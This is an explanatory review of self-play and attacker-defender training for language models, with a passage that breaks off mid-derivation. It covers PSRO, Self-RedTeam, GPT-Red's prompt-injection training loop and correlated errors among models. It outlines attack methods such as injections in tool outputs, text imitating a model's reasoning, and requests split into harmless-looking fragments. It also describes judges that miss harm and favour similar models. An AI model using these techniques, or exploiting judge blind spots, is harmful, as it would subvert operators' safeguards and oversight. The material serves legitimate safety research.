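# Diversity collapse and shared blind spots in agents trained against each other

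## How agents are trained against each other, and what a shared blind spot is

Self-play trains an agent against itself, its own earlier versions, or other agents that learn alongside it. All the agents that play against one another, including saved earlier versions, form a population. Much of the strength of chess and Go programs comes from self-play. More recently, several groups have applied it to language models. One model learns to write attacks, and another model, or the same model in a second role, learns to withstand them.

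When agents train against each other, nobody has to supply the opponents. A fixed opponent soon stops being useful, because once the learner wins nearly every game, the results carry almost no information about what to change. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows this for games that follow the Elo rating formula, where the learning signal vanishes as the gap in skill grows. An opponent that improves in step with the learner avoids this problem, but the learner then faces only strategies that the agents it trains with can play. If none of them can exploit a certain weakness, training does not push the learner to fix it. A blind spot is a weakness that an agent's training opponents do not expose, and it is shared when several agents have it.

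### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce the theory. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so one player's gain is always the other's loss (a zero-sum game). A strategy can be a single move or a random mixture of moves.

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game, rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25, so paper is the best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. The value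 of the game is the average score that the first player can guarantee by equilibrium play, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0.

A strategy's exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent can win against it beyond the value of the game. The even mixture has an exploitability of 0, the rock-heavy mixture 0.25, and "always rock" 1. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, instead add up what both players could gain by deviating, so a pair of always-rock players would score 2.

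If ten agents all play rock, every game between them is a draw and each averages 0. Ten agents that chose rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability would also average 0 in the long run, so the internal score doesn't distinguish the safest possible population from one that loses every game to an opponent who plays paper. To tell the two apart, researchers have to freeze the population and then train a fresh adversary, an opponent whose only purpose is to beat it.

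### Growing a population

The simplest form of self-play trains a new version of an agent to beat the current one, then replaces the current one with it. In rock-paper-scissors, this produces a cycle in which paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent never gets better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes a local improvement is also a global one, and that this assumption fails in games with cycles.

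Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, deals with the circle by keeping the old agents. One round goes as follows:

1. The members of the population play one another, and a table records the average payoff of each pairing.
2. A solver computes from the table a mixture over the members. The usual choice is the Nash equilibrium of the small game in which only those members are available.
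3. The mixture stays fixed while a new agent trains against it, usually by reinforcement learning, until it approximates a best response.
4. The new agent joins the population, and the next round begins.

Lanctot and colleagues start from random play, which in rock-paper-scissors would already be the equilibrium. Starting from rock makes the rounds visible.

| Population | Equilibrium mixture of its members | Best response to the mixture | Exploitability of the mixture |
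|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing scores above 0 | 0 |

The population doubles between the top two rows, but its exploitability stays the same. Adding members, even different ones, does not necessarily make a population less exploitable.

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, this loop must end at a Nash equilibrium if the best responses are exact, though in the worst case, such as rock-paper-scissors, it does so only after adding every strategy. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) warns that the guarantees do not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. Even in those games, they depend on finding an exact best response in step 3. Nobody can compute one in Go or in open conversation, so the new agent is only the best that a particular learning method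 could find, and the exploitability researchers measure with it is a lower bound on the true figure.

If the learning method never finds paper, then starting from rock, step 3 can offer only rock, which draws, or scissors, which loses. The loop stops immediately, with a measured exploitability of 0 when the true value is 1. Scissors also looks worthless, although it beats paper, the missing move. Bighashdel and colleagues use an existing term for this end point, a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning one that nobody has refuted with the resources available.

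An agent's lineage is everything that went into making it: its backbone (the network architecture and starting weights), its training data, its search or learning method, and the judge that scored it, if there was one. If a population's gap comes from its lineage, new members with the same lineage will probably have it too. A new adversary with that lineage may also have the gap, so a failed attempt to beat the population is evidence against a gap only to the extent that the adversary was capable of finding one.

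Lanctot and colleagues measured a related but different problem. They ran the same training experiment several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from separate runs. In Laser Tag, a small first-person game in which players score by tagging each other with a beam, two agents from the same run collected a combined 30.44 points on the easiest map, while pairs from different runs collected 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the map where players could see the least, the loss was 72%. In two other games that needed little coordination, it was about 2% or less. A parallel version of PSRO, in which agents train against mixtures of other agents, cut the Laser Tag losses to between 5.5% and 15%. So agents can fit themselves closely to their training partners, and training against a population reduces this a good deal. Because the runs differed only in their seed, the test would not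 have revealed a weakness that all of them shared.

### Attackers and defenders

For language models, the game is a conversation. The attacker learns to make the defender fail, for instance by getting it to answer a request it should decline, and the defender learns to resist. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles. In each round, the model first acts as attacker and rewrites a seed request to get past the defences. It then acts as defender and responds, seeing only the rewritten request. A judge, itself a trained model, labels whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. The defender's score from these labels is the negative of the attacker's, and the training algorithm updates the model on both roles.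 Some seeds are harmless requests, which the attacker rewrites to look suspicious. The defender loses points for refusing these, because otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

Other designs use a separate attacker and defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains them in turn, freezing one while the other learns and switching every ten steps in the main recipe. The attacker first trains alone against a frozen model, because otherwise the defender dominates, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trains one attacker against several defenders that learn at the same time.

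Liu and colleagues prove that if training in their game reached a Nash equilibrium, the defender would answer every possible prompt safely. Their judge gives a plain refusal a score of 0 and unsafe answers a negative score. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least 0. If some prompt drew a lower score than that, the attacker could gain by switching to it, and the pair would not have been in equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. A more important limit for shared blind spots is that "safely" here means safely according to the judge. An unsafe answer that the judge scores as safe gives the attacker no reward, so training does not steer the attacker towards it, and both players end up with the judge's blind spot.

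The update itself often uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each output against others produced for the same prompt. The score is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the attacker writes four attacks for one objective and the judge gives them rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the two higher-scoring attacks more likely and the other two less likely. (With the sample formula for the standard deviation, the advantages would be ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.) If all four rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the advantage is undefined. Bullwinkel and colleagues set it to zero in that case, so the group contributes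 nothing to the update.

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a side effect of the division, a bias towards prompts on which nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail. When one attack in eight succeeds, with a reward of 1 against 0 for the rest, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when half succeed. The formula also does not measure how similar the attacks are, so the two that scored 0.8 receive the same advantage whether they are near-copies of each other or have nothing in common.

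### Three meanings of "collapse"

Writers use "collapse", or "diversity collapse", to mean at least three things: one agent's behaviour narrows, several agents become alike, or agents that still look different all fail in the same situations. Any of these can happen without the other two, as rock-paper-scissors again shows.

Suppose three rock-paper-scissors agents all play the even mixture, and then one settles on rock, one on paper and one on scissors. Each agent's behaviour is now as narrow as it can be, but the three are less alike than before, and no single move beats them all. If the three specialists all switch back to the even mixture, they become identical, while each one's behaviour broadens and its exploitability falls to zero. Agents can also share a weakness without having narrowed or grown more alike. If one agent has always played scissors with the left hand and another has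 always played it with the right, their movements differ and neither has changed, but rock beats both. Balduzzi and colleagues make much the same point using a payoff table with a duplicate scissors, and they define diversity so that differences in policy count only if they lead to differences in results.

Narrowing within a single agent is well documented in language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attacker drifted towards a small set of framings during training. Evidence of a common failure is harder to interpret. The same researchers trained an attacker against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and then tested it on three smaller models from Microsoft, Meta and Google. On one set of held-out harmful requests, the attack success rate (the share of requests on which the defender failed) was between 88% and 93% for each of the three, so all three must have failed on at least 71%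 of the same requests. But this attacker adapts to the defender's replies over several turns, so it may have beaten each model in a different way, and small models may simply have many weaknesses. A common failure in the strict sense requires the same attack to work on different agents for the same reason. That is why much of the discussion returns to Go, where several strong programs lost to one unusual style of play.

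### Four views and three questions

Researchers disagree about how far competition can fix diversity collapse and shared blind spots. Some think competition produces enough variety by itself, because a defender that keeps repairing the weaknesses that beat it forces the attacker to find new attacks. Others think its effect is limited when agents share an origin, because they cannot show each other a move that none of them can find. Those who favour diversity rewards argue that training must reward agents for being different, because rewarding only wins will not keep them different. Their critics reply that these rewards may create variety by making some agents play worse, without exposing any new weaknesses in the others.

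These views differ on three factual questions. The first is what narrows the range of attacks during training. If the cause is an opponent that doesn't change, training against one that does should fix it, but if the cause is the update rule or the reward, competition will not be enough. The second is whether removing a weakness shared by a whole population takes new data, a different network, or a different kind of search, or just an opponent that targets it directly. The third is whether a new adversary finds less to exploit in populations with higher diversity scores.

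## The case that competition keeps a population varied

The argument for competition is that an attacker that relies on one trick trains its opponent to beat that trick, so nobody has to reward variety. Suppose attack A works 80% of the time and attack B works 30% of the time. If the defender never changes, the attacker does best by always using A, and reinforcement learning pushes it to do so. But a defender that also trains will meet A repeatedly and learn to resist it. Once A works only 10% of the time, B works better, and the same update rule pushes the attacker away from A. Once the defender has learned to resist B too, only a third kind of attack will work well.

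This works only if the attacker still tries B occasionally when A stops working. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the attacker actually produces, so the defender has to learn to resist A before the attacker stops producing B altogether. The defender also has to stay resistant to A while it learns to resist B, or the two agents may cycle between the same two attacks indefinitely.

Even when both conditions hold, the argument mainly gives reason to expect change over time. An attacker that uses only A early in training and only B later has exposed two weaknesses without being varied at any one moment. It will keep several attacks in use at once only if they yield about the same reward against a single defender, or if it faces several defenders with different weaknesses.

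### A defender that learns, and one that stays fixed

Self-RedTeam, the system in which Liu and colleagues have one model play both attacker and defender, provides a fairly direct test. They trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In each role the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the other role never sees that reasoning. Using one model saves memory, but Liu and colleagues also give a more interesting reason for it. If both roles start from the same place, they argue, the model can find and correct its own blind spots instead of fitting itself to the habits of an outside attacker. (Sharing weights has a cost too, since the defender's habit of refusing can leak into the attacker.)

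For comparison, they trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender. They measured variety in wording by counting word sequences that recur across attacks. To measure variety in meaning, they used a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. The co-trained attacker's output was 17.8% more diverse in meaning. The attacker trained against the fixed defender drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from unrelated requests. Its rewrites also became less faithful to the original request.

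A rewrite can change its topic and wording while relying on the same trick, so Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into a published list of 35 tactics. They summarised the results with the entropy of the tactic shares *p*:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The effective number of tactics is 2 to the power H. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, H would be 2 and the effective number would be 4. The attacker trained alone used a single tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, for 86.3% of its attacks, and its effective number was 1.9. The co-trained attacker used its most common tactic for 29.8% of its attacks, and its effective number was 4.6.

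That is a large difference, though 4.6 is still a small part of a list of 35. The gap is smaller for harmless seed requests alone, with entropies of 2.29 and 1.71, or about 4.9 and 3.3 tactics.

Liu and colleagues also measure novelty, but the result is harder to interpret. They use perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. A perplexity of 8.62 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among 8.62 equally likely options. The base model's perplexity was 24.74 on the co-trained attacker's output and, according to the main text, 8.62 on the output of the attacker trained alone. The appendix, however, gives 8.62 for the untrained model's attacks and lists no figure for the attacker trained alone. If the appendix is right, the comparison shows only that training moved the attacker away from its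 starting point. Almost any training would raise the number, because a model usually predicts its own writing well. Competition also does not account for the whole rise. Self-play alone reached 20.00, and the version that reached 24.74 also had supervised training on harmless conversations, which Liu and colleagues add to preserve the model's conversational quality.

In the same appendix table, the attacker's diversity score rises about 4%, from 0.832 before training to 0.866 after self-play. If that rise can be compared with the 17.8% lead over the attacker trained alone, self-play mostly preserved variety that the attacker trained alone lost, and added only a little.

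Another result in the same work shows that a learning opponent was not enough by itself to keep attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning and kept the self-play, the attacks were the least diverse of all, less diverse even than those of the attacker with a fixed target. The comparison between co-training and training the attacker alone is also confounded, because co-training both lets the opponent learn and teaches the attacker's own weights to defend. Experiments with frozen defenders, discussed later, complicate the link between a fixed target and a narrow attacker.

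If co-training exposes more weaknesses, its defenders should also resist attacks from other sources better, but the evidence is mixed. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% of the time after training on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions included the supervised training. However, WildJailbreak also supplied the seed requests for training. On a collection of role-play jailbreaks that circulated online, the figures were 10.6% and 10.4%, and self-play gave no advantage for four of the five models. Without the supervised training, self-play did better on all three Qwen models, by 6 to 8 percentage points, and worse on the standard Llama model.

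*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender in turn, as separate models, and compared this with training the defender against a frozen attacker. The defender that faced the learning attacker failed on 19.8% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, while the one that faced the frozen attacker failed on 12.7%. But the first defender was more useful on harmless requests that sound dangerous, answering 94.5% of them, compared with 81.2% for the second.

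### Several defenders at once

The largest published attempt to put the argument into practice is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI described in July 2026. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions it should ignore. In a direct injection, a user's message tries to override rules set by the developer. In an indirect one, the instructions sit in something the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. Wallace and colleagues start the attacker from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and repeat the following loop:

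1. The system draws a task and chooses one of several defenders to carry it out.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
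4. Automatic checks give a reward of 0 to any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with the task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it cannot win by ignoring everything it reads.
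7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues used about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models. They also ran smaller experiments to track the attacker's success against one defender over time. The success rate repeatedly fell when the defender repaired a weakness and rose again when the attacker found another, as the argument predicts. Later versions of the attacker were better against almost every version of the defender, including the early ones, so the competition wasn't simply repeating itself.

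The kinds of attack also changed. Crude attempts to override instructions came first, and more elaborate attacks, such as text written to look like the defender's own reasoning, appeared later. Researchers outside OpenAI independently discovered that technique at about the same time, so self-play can reach attacks that people also consider worth finding.

The evidence about variety is weaker. Wallace and colleagues report that in preliminary runs with a single learning defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Under the simple argument, a learning defender should have prevented this. They also report that attackers trained without a learning defender were more prone to collapse, but they give no figures for either claim. They judge, from reading its output, that the finished GPT-Red produces very different attacks, even within one environment, but they publish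 no count of tactics like Liu and colleagues'.

Wallace and colleagues' solution to the collapse was to use more defenders. An attack that beats all of them would still be worth repeating, so they chose defenders that resist different kinds of attack, which gives the attacker a reason to find each one's weaknesses. They illustrate this with an early run in which one attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. They took the attacks that had worked on one defender and tried them on the other eight, where many but not all still worked.

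Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to study its opponents and adapt its attacks to them. That seems reasonable, but attacks can transfer incompletely without being varied. An attacker that can test its drafts may use one basic trick every time and adjust the details to suit each defender, and those details could fail against other defenders. Someone would have to sort the attacks by tactic to tell whether this happened. All nine defenders were frozen, so any variety in this run came from differences between them, not from defenders repairing their weaknesses. The run therefore supports a narrower claim, that an attacker can produce varied attacks when someone supplies a varied set of defenders.

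### How far the gains reach

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues then tested that model on attacks that it had not trained on.

| Attacks | How they differed from the training attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, by GPT-Red, held back in advance | The stronger half of a set of attacks, one dataset from each domain, and all agentic coding tasks | Resisted more than 50% in each group, and up to 89% |
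| Indirect, by GPT-Red, newly written | GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios modelled on a 2025 public competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Indirect, by people | Attacks that human competitors wrote for that competition | None succeeded, after a human check corrected one grading error |
| Direct, imitating the model's own reasoning | Attacks from a training run that specialised in this technique | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

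Some of the measured improvements are large. The test with human-written attacks matters most for the argument about variety, because people do not share GPT-Red's training. But it is less demanding than it sounds, because the competitors wrote their attacks in 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed, and could not try again after the model resisted them. Most of the other attacks come from GPT-Red or from attackers trained in a similar way. OpenAI says its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which helps explain why it relies so much on its own.

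GPT-Red is also closely related to the models it attacks. It starts from GPT-5.5, and its defenders are earlier OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. In a rerun of the 2025 competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human competitors in 13%, according to OpenAI figures reported by IT Brief UK. The defender was GPT-5.1, another related model. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find whole classes of attack that it never considers.

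GPT-Red also beat an AI agent from another company, Andon Labs. The agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and after practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got it to cut a price, order an expensive item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that GPT-Red's skill extends beyond its training tasks, but one success against one agent cannot show how much it misses.

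Outside evidence on GPT-5.6 is limited, and the most relevant figures come from a competitor. The Hacker News (2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, fails a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injections. But the two models were almost level on a benchmark of indirect injections that Anthropic reported with its Opus 5 model. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

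Perhaps GPT-5.6 learned to resist the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to write but remained vulnerable to others. A shared blind spot would produce that pattern, but so could several other things. Anthropic's benchmark uses different tasks and a different attacker, and an attacker is more likely to succeed within 15 attempts than on one. GPT-5.5 is not a clean comparison either, because OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's results come from its own evaluation framework and still need independent testing.

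### Competition over a fixed set of niches

A broader version of the argument comes from ecology. Two species that live in exactly the same way compete for everything, so one of them dies out or finds another way to live. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) applies this to eight identical learners that predict weather, traffic, commodity prices and other data. Conditions switch between four or six regimes, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather, and each learner chooses among five prediction methods. Only the learner with the best result in a round updates its estimates of how well the methods work. Each learner also has an "affinity" for each regime, recorded as weights that sum to 1, and the winner increases its weight for the current regime.

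Li measures specialization as 1 − H/log R, where H is the entropy of a learner's affinities and R is the number of regimes. The score is 0 if a learner's affinities are equal across all regimes and 1 if they are entirely on one. With four regimes, a learner split evenly between two of them scores 0.5. Learners averaged 0.747 with a bonus for doing well in their preferred regime, 0.329 without it, and 0.127 when they chose methods at random. Li concludes that competition is enough to produce specialization and that the bonus only speeds it up.

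The 0.329 figure matters most because it was measured without any reward for specializing, but it supports less than Li claims. Without that reward, a learner's affinity only records where the learner has recently won, and affects neither its choice of method nor who wins. The score also measures how concentrated each learner is, not how much the learners differ. Eight learners that all won only in clear weather would each score 1, and Li acknowledges, in discussing environments with a single regime, that scores can be high when the population has no diversity.

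The competition in Li's experiment also differs from that in attacker training. Only one learner can win each round, so a learner that copies a successful neighbour immediately has to compete with it for the same wins. Li expects softer competition to produce less specialization. When a language model trains as an attacker, two copies of the same successful attack both earn the reward, so duplication isn't penalized until the defender has learned to resist that attack. Li also designed the regimes and methods by hand so that different methods would suit different conditions. The learners could divide up these niches but could not invent a sixth method.

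### Weaknesses that no opponent can find

Whether attackers can invent methods is central to the case for competition, and Wen and colleagues offer some evidence that they can. They first trained their attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request. During the competition, it began to combine these in ways the examples did not, for instance by putting a request into a role-play and then translating the result into another language. Wen and colleagues see this as a new skill built from simpler ones. But each part of the combination was in the starting data, and they report that what the attacker explores depends heavily on that data and on the model's capacity.

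Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against one another. The attacker improved early on, but later had increasing difficulty finding more effective attacks, and the contest settled down. They interpret this as an approach to equilibrium. It could equally be a resource-bounded equilibrium, in which better attacks exist but this attacker lacks the means to find them. The two look the same from inside the training run. Testing the attacker on other defenders would not distinguish them, because the question is whether it is missing weaknesses in this defender.

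A rare kind of attack may never appear during training. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites half of the 26,000 seed requests, so it writes about 13,000 attacks. If it would produce a certain kind of attack once in a million attempts, the chance that this attack appears even once is roughly 1.3%. Unless it appears, it earns no reward, and the defender never trains against it.

Supporters of competition can fairly reply that the odds change during training. Each successful attack makes similar ones more likely, and many small steps may lead to an attack that the original model would almost never have written. GPT-Red's more elaborate attacks appeared late, which fits that account. But training keeps moving in that direction only if each step earns a reward, or at least doesn't lose too much. If every draft on the way to an attack fails, training does not push the attacker toward it.

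This limits Liu and colleagues' argument for starting both roles from the same model. Such a model can correct only the blind spots it can expose as the attacker. Adding defenders does not change that, and adding attackers helps only if at least one can find what the others miss.

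## The case that a common origin leaves common blind spots

Suppose five attackers look for a flaw in a defender, and each has a 0.2 probability of missing it. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032.

Now suppose that something the attackers have in common, such as a gap in their training data, has a 0.1 probability of making all of them miss the flaw, and that otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. To keep each attacker's overall miss rate at 0.2, q must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, so q = 1/9. The probability that all n attackers miss the flaw is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ.

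| Attackers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.10002 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.10000 |

When some misses have a shared cause, adding a second attacker helps a good deal, but adding more hardly helps, because extra attackers can remove only the independent misses.

A much weaker shared cause would still matter, and it would be hard to notice. If it operates with probability 0.01, the correlation between any two attackers' misses is only about 0.04, but all five attackers miss the flaw about 1% of the time, 32 times as often as independent attackers would. Comparing agents in pairs can therefore make a population look more independent than it is.

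These probabilities are invented. The argument depends on whether real agents share such causes, and on how often those causes matter.

### Four ways to inherit a failure

The simplest cause of common blind spots is a shared base model. When a developer builds several agents from one set of weights, each starts with the original's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) give the example of two of Meta's Llama models, one that handles only text and one that also handles images. On test questions that both got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues note that this would be expected if Meta built the image model on the related text model.

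Data can also pass on a gap, including data that agents produce for each other. *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* describes a single model that alternates between writing bugs and fixing them. Its only check is automatic tests, which show whether a repair works but not whether a programmer would make that mistake. As the model got better at fixing bugs, it wrote harder ones, but these could become less like the bugs found in practice. It then got better at fixing its own bugs and worse at fixing real ones. GPT-Red may have a similar gap. Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on attacks spread over several turns, tasks that involve more than text, and requests for prohibited content. A defender that relied on GPT-Red for practice would also get less practice in these areas.

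Agents with different backbones may still become alike if they learn in the same way. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained attackers from three model families, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, to make "mosaic" attacks, which split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. During training, the spread between families fell by a factor of 1.3 to 4.2 on each of the six language features measured. For example, the share of words from the original request that reappeared in the last question ranged from 12.1% to 25.6% before training and from 12.3% to 15.7% afterwards. The learning method may not be the only cause, since the attackers also shared training requests, and a Qwen model judged both the Qwen and the DeepSeek runs.

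Agents can become alike without sharing a failure, but there is older evidence that self-play can leave them with one in common. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes simulated robot contests in which researchers trained new opponents against strong self-play agents. The new opponents won by confusing those agents, without becoming good players in general. Self-play had prepared the agents for skilled opponents but not for these. The defeats of strong Go programs may be another example.

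The last way a common origin can leave a shared blind spot is through the judge. In the mosaic experiments, separate copies of the original Qwen model judged Qwen's training runs, and the same was true of Gemma. If Qwen can't detect that several innocent-looking answers add up to something harmful, the defender trained from it and the judge may both miss the harm.

Judges can also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had a large Qwen model mark answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version with a key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

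### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured shared errors on a much larger scale, using the answers that hundreds of models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, so that two good models would not count as similar just because both are usually right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
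|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | about 60% | 33.3% |

Nearly every pair agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random, but random guessing is a weak comparison. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. When two models both got it wrong, they would choose the same option 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time, even if each chose independently. The most popular wrong option may be tempting because the models learned from similar text, or because the question is misleading. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, since good models would agree on the answer that the key marks as wrong.

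Differences between pairs of models are better evidence about lineage, because every pair faces the same kinds of question. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and having the same base architecture with another 7.6, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Two models with the same architecture may not have the same starting weights, so shared architecture only approximates a shared backbone. On Helm, coming from the same company was associated with 2.2 points more agreement. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared company was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

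On Helm, the estimates also imply that agreement is about 13.5 points higher when both models in a pair are one standard deviation more accurate than average. That is six times the effect of a shared company. So a group made up of the best model from each of several companies may be less independent than it appears.

It can also be hard to know which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, but Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

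Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. They compare how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their errors evenly across the wrong options, they would both be right on 49% of questions and share a wrong answer on 3%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near-tie.

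Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend in a preliminary analysis, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The researchers also suggest that switching to a different kind of network may not be enough to restore variety in models' mistakes.

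Nine judge models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held after controlling for the judged model's accuracy, with remaining correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In a training experiment, larger models learned from smaller models' labels and gained more on tasks where the pair's errors overlapped less. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A teacher seems to help most when it has knowledge the student lacks, and the same may be true of an opponent.

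### Models that train on one another's output

Hundreds of finished models can show that errors overlap, but not how the overlap develops. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, followed small groups of models through repeated training on their own output. They compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models, all starting as identical copies of OPT-125m or GPT-2, two small language models:

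1. They divided a fixed amount of human-written text equally among the models in a group and trained each on its own share.
2. Each model wrote continuations of passages from its share.
3. They pooled and shuffled the new text, then divided it equally for the next round of training.
4. In every round, they measured the models' average perplexity on separate human-written text, where a lower figure means better prediction.

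A single model did best over the first few rounds, when having all the data helped, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. The groups of 16 started poorly and improved with time, and in a longer test of 20 rounds with OPT, the best group size continued to grow. The smallest groups declined more when the models were larger. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round helped, though Hodel and West report that the number of models had a larger effect.

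Their explanation is that models with different strengths correct one another's errors, while a single model cannot recover information it loses. That is plausible, but models in a group may decline more slowly partly because they make fewer updates and so change less. The total amount of text is fixed, so each model in a group of 16 trains on a sixteenth as much generated text per round as a model on its own.

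Hodel and West's measure of diversity doesn't settle this, because it ignores how similarly the models behave. It is the exponential of the entropy of the models' shares, which is just the number of models here because all shares are equal. The outcome measured is also general prediction, with no opponent trying to exploit the models. For populations that train on their own games or attacks, this experiment mainly gives reason to worry about the case where a single model learns only from itself.

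### One set of weights in both roles

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam comes close to that situation, although it also relies on an outside judge and a dataset of requests. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another system in which one model plays both roles and returns to its earlier failures to learn from them.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker. Let r be the defender's reward, which is positive when it resists an attack and negative when it fails. The combined update for the two roles is the average of

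r × (∇ log P(response | attack) − ∇ log P(attack))

where P is the probability that the model gives to a text, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest. If the defender resists, the update makes its response more likely and the attack less likely. If it fails, the update does the reverse.

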